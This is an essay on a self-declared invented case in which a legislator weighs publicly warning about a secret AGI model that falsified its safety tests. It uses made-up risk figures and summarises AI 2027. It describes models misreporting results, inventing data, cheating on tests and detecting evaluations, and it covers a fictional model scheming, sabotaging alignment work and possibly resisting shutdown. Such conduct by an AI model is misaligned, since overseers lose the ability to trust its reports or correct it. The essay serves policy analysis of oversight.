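This case and its numbers are invented. A member of an intelligence committee learns that the newest model in a secret AGI program has falsified its safety test results, reporting passes where the original records show failures. The program's managers say they have dealt with the problem, and they plan to let the model direct most of their research starting in three months. Intelligence analysts think a rival state is six months behind.

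Public evidence makes the falsified tests plausible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving unreleased models and training runs. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model could not find the earnings figures it needed, so it made them up. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats on a task might well cover up a failed safety test too, though the two are not the same.

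### Five options compared

Catastrophe here means humans permanently losing control of an AGI, whether the program or the rival built it. The member starts by assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe, then estimates how many percentage points each option would add or remove.

| Option | Points removed | Points added | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Pressure inside government | 1 | 0 | 9% |
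| Bare risk-only warning | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Warning backed by summarised test results and an outside panel | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Full release, including methods | 5.5 | 5 | 9.5% |

Private pressure removes only one point because the managers have already decided to go ahead. The bare warning removes only three because some listeners will dismiss it, and it adds one because the rival may hurry. Test results and a panel make the warning harder for officials to dismiss, but they also make it more convincing to the rival. Full release would let more experts check the work, which removes another half point, but the methods could save the rival months of research.

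These figures show how the parts of the decision fit together. They are not estimates of the risk from any real program.

### What the ranking depends on

The bare warning beats private pressure only if it adds less than 2 points of risk, whereas the backed warning can add up to 4 before private pressure becomes the better choice. If the backed warning still adds 1.5 points, it beats private pressure as long as it removes more than 2.5, half of what the member expects.

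Private pressure would match the backed warning if it removed 3.5 points. That could happen if the managers agreed in writing to postpone the handover and let outsiders check that they had postponed it.

The 10% starting point matters if a warning removes a share of the danger instead of a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose the backed warning halves the program's risk and private pressure removes a tenth of it, while racing still adds 1.5 points. The backed warning is then better than private pressure only if the starting risk is above 3.75%. If the starting risk is 2%, the warning raises the total risk to 2.5%.

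Assembling a panel also takes time. If the delay would reduce the benefit of the backed warning by more than 30%, the member would do better to give the bare warning today. With the handover three months away, waiting a month could reduce the benefit by nearly that much, so the member should ask for the panel at once. If officials refuse to admit a panel, the member can't give a backed warning unless the committee already employs people who can do the work.

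### Evidence that would move the figures

The added risk from racing depends on the rival's existing knowledge, its spare resources, and what it learns about its own systems. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that could detect when someone was evaluating them. Chinese officials who heard that an American model had falsified its tests might doubt their own models. If they slowed down to check, the warning would reduce the danger from the rival.

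The added risk also depends on how much the two governments trust each other. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a mathematical model of two firms racing towards a disaster. The firms always race until it happens if trust is low, and are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high. At levels in between, they may both stop immediately or both race to ruin, and either outcome is stable because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Two governments in that middle range might go either way after a warning. Evidence that they already have a working channel on AI safety, or some means of checking each other's promises, would justify a lower figure for added risk.

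The member should also ask how analysts estimated the program's lead at six months. If the managers spend three months building better tests while the rival keeps its pace, that lead shrinks to three months. If the rival is really two months behind, the same pause puts the rival a month ahead, and officials will resist pausing much harder.

A scheduled vote with nearly enough support to pass would justify a higher figure for the points removed. If the panel found that a software fault had mislabelled the results, the 10% would fall, perhaps by enough to make any public warning a mistake.

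### The text of a backed warning

Suppose officials admit a panel and it confirms the problem, but the managers still won't wait. The member could then say the following.

| What the warning states | What it omits, and why |
|---|---|
| "The government is building artificial general intelligence in secret." | The agency, sites and contractors. Voters can object without them, and saboteurs could use them. |
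| "Its newest model reported passing 40 safety tests. The original records show that it failed nine of them." | How the model falsified the results, which might help someone reproduce the behaviour, and how staff noticed, which might help the model avoid detection next time. |
| "Six outside experts with clearances have read the records. The program chose three and I chose three. All six confirm that the model falsified the results." | The experts' detailed reasoning, because it would describe the model. |
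| "They disagree about how likely a disaster is, but none of them thinks the present tests can rule one out." | A probability. It would become the headline, and nobody outside could check it. |
| "The managers still intend to let this model direct most of their research within months." | The date, which would tell a rival how long it has to interfere. |
| "I asked them to wait for better tests. They refused." | The letters themselves, which discuss how the tests work. |
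| "On 9 February I will ask the House to forbid the handover until the same experts confirm that new tests work." | The rival's position. The six-month estimate comes from intelligence, and it would show the rival how close Washington thinks the race is. |
| "I will not answer questions about how the model works or how anyone found the problem." | Even harmless answers, because answering some questions would make the refusals informative. |

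The sentence about research is the riskiest, because the rival would learn from it that the model is good enough to direct a laboratory. The member keeps it because it explains why Congress has to act in February. "The managers intend to give this model much more responsibility" would reveal less, and would be better if analysts thought the rival still doubted that AI could run research.

The sentence about the nine failed tests is much safer, and OpenAI has published comparable accounts of its own models' misconduct. The company said decisions about AI should "draw on evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine". The member's listeners would still be relying on an account of the evidence, because only the panel has examined the records.

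Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an AI evaluator, show what a panel can add. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the report without redactions and assessed the redactions themselves, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, which had concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own later tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. The member's panel should likewise say separately whether officials are right and whether their evidence shows it, since a program can be safe for reasons its managers haven't demonstrated.

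The member could also have the panel check the text, then show it to the managers a day or two before the speech. The managers might use the time to obstruct it, but they might also spot a dangerous clue that the panel missed. Anthropic took similar steps before publishing its attack on HAWK, asking outside academics to validate the results and giving advance copies to government and industry partners, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

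### If the program targets domestic opponents

In a different version of the case, the tests are honest and the model works, but the member has seen a plan to use it to read the messages of the president's domestic opponents and disrupt their campaigns. The feared catastrophe is now a permanent seizure of power, and security agencies will start using the system in three months.

Private pressure could backfire, because some of the officials who receive the complaint may be behind the plan. They might bring the date forward or stop briefing the member. Suppose private pressure removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 2, raising the total from 10% to 11%. An immediate warning that names the intended use removes 4 points and adds 1, giving 7%. It removes more than the bare warning in the original case because voters can see what is wrong with the plan without an expert. A backed warning would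 normally remove 5 points, but if it loses 40% of that benefit because gathering support takes six weeks, it removes only 3. It also adds 1.5 points, giving 8.5%, so the member should speak sooner with less support.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 work of forecasting fiction by the AI Futures Project, gives another reason to hurry. It suggests that Congress could do little if AI systems throughout government, industry and the military were all on the other side, but could still have real influence if the people controlling those systems were divided. A warning should therefore come before the agencies depend on the system, and preferably while some of the people in charge still object.

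The main point of the warning also changes to the intended use, which the first warning left out. The member no longer needs the test results, and a panel of engineers couldn't determine what officials intend. A sentence from the plan would be better evidence, provided it names the kind of target without describing the surveillance method. The member should name individual targets only with their consent, since publishing their names could expose private information or endanger them.

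The demand would also be different. In one ending of *AI 2027*, all members of the committee in charge and their staff can read the logs of everything anyone asks the AI to do. Congress could demand the same access for cleared members of both parties. This wouldn't stop an official who had secretly trained the system to be loyal to them, so independent experts would also need to check the system for hidden loyalties.

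### If thieves could copy the model

In another version of the case, the model has falsified its tests and its weights are also poorly guarded. If the member publicly warns voters, spies and criminals will also learn that there is something worth stealing, even if the warning doesn't mention security.

Suppose this adds 4 points to the risk after a backed warning, on top of the 1.5 from racing. The risk rises to 10.5%, which is worse than with silence. With private pressure it is still 9%, and that pressure may work better than usual because even managers who dismiss the failed tests don't want anyone to steal their model.

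The member should therefore get the weights secured before speaking, just as OpenAI asks people who report security flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix. A program close to AGI can't have unlimited time, so the member might give officials four weeks. If the wait removes a fifth of the warning's benefit but the repair reduces the added risk of theft to half a point, the backed warning cuts risk by 4 points and adds 2, for a risk of 8%. That is worse than the original 6.5%, but better than staying with private pressure.

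The eventual warning should still leave out the old weakness, because the repair may be incomplete. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, AI companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights. A government program would have that help, but the member should still ask cleared security testers to try to steal a harmless substitute file before trusting the repair. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends planning a response to theft in advance. If no plan exists, the member should ask for one during the four weeks.

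Even if officials miss the deadline, going public would do more harm than good on these figures. The member would have to press harder in private, for example by telling more cleared colleagues. The answer changes if there is good evidence that the rival has already copied the weights, because going public would then add much less risk of theft.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* also contains the most detailed public story about a warning of this kind. In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company working closely with the government, has a secret model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers write an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 is working against them.

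The evidence that Agent-4 is scheming is circumstantial and falls short of proof. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as though it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that look for suspicious patterns inside the model suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though they also give false alarms. Experiments on other models show that if Agent-4 were scheming, the company's methods might not detect or remove the scheming.

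In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The newspaper also reports on the model's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. This goes beyond a risk-only disclosure because it shows rivals what the model can do, but there is no sign that it reveals the training method.

The public is furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. Congress subpoenas officials and OpenBrain staff. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China and Russia join them. The White House sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain and tells the public that the company used to be out of control but now has proper oversight.

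The committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The fictional Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The story splits here into two endings:

- In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.
- In the other, public pressure and the members' own fears produce a 6–4 vote to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and it shuts the model down. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

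The same leak precedes both endings, so a legislator can't use the story to estimate how likely a warning is to work. The story does show how two changed votes could change the outcome, and it suggests how little time a warning might leave. In the first ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, about two months after the leak.

Several steps are assumptions. The memo turns out to be right, but a real legislator might be exposing a false alarm. China has already stolen an earlier model and put almost all its computing power into one project, so the leak can hardly make it race harder, which would put the added risk in the invented case close to zero. In the story, China responds partly by amplifying the warning and calling for a pause, which a rival might well do if it expected to lose.

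The second ending also assumes that Agent-4 lets people shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) calls it plausible that such a model would resist. In that scenario, OpenBrain also has two American competitors only a month behind, so stopping one program might just put another in the lead.

The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as a forecast and says it does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. It thinks slowing down was better than racing, but admits that the happier ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI laboratories more transparent. A legislator who issued a warning would be asking for much less, perhaps only better tests before one handover.

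### Are invented probabilities worse than none?

A critic could object that these figures are falsely precise. Nobody can tell a 6.5% risk from an 8% one in a program that only a few people have seen, and a member who already wants to speak can adjust the numbers until they favour speaking. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, offered his figures for misalignment only as a forced guess.

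However, a member who refuses to use numbers still has to choose, and in choosing makes assumptions about those numbers. Someone who picks private pressure over the backed warning because of racing must believe that the warning would add more than 4 points of risk, or that it would remove much less than 5. If they write that assumption down, a colleague can dispute a particular part of it, whereas a claim like "Disclosure would be reckless" is much harder to check.

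This doesn't make the numbers accurate, so the member should use ranges instead of single figures. Suppose the backed warning might remove 2 to 6 points of risk and add 0.5 to 4. The resulting risk is then between 4.5% and 12%, so the warning could be the best option in the original table or worse than all the others. Nearly half the spread comes from uncertainty about the added risk. Before speaking, the member should therefore press intelligence officials on what the rival already knows and how many of its chips are still free.
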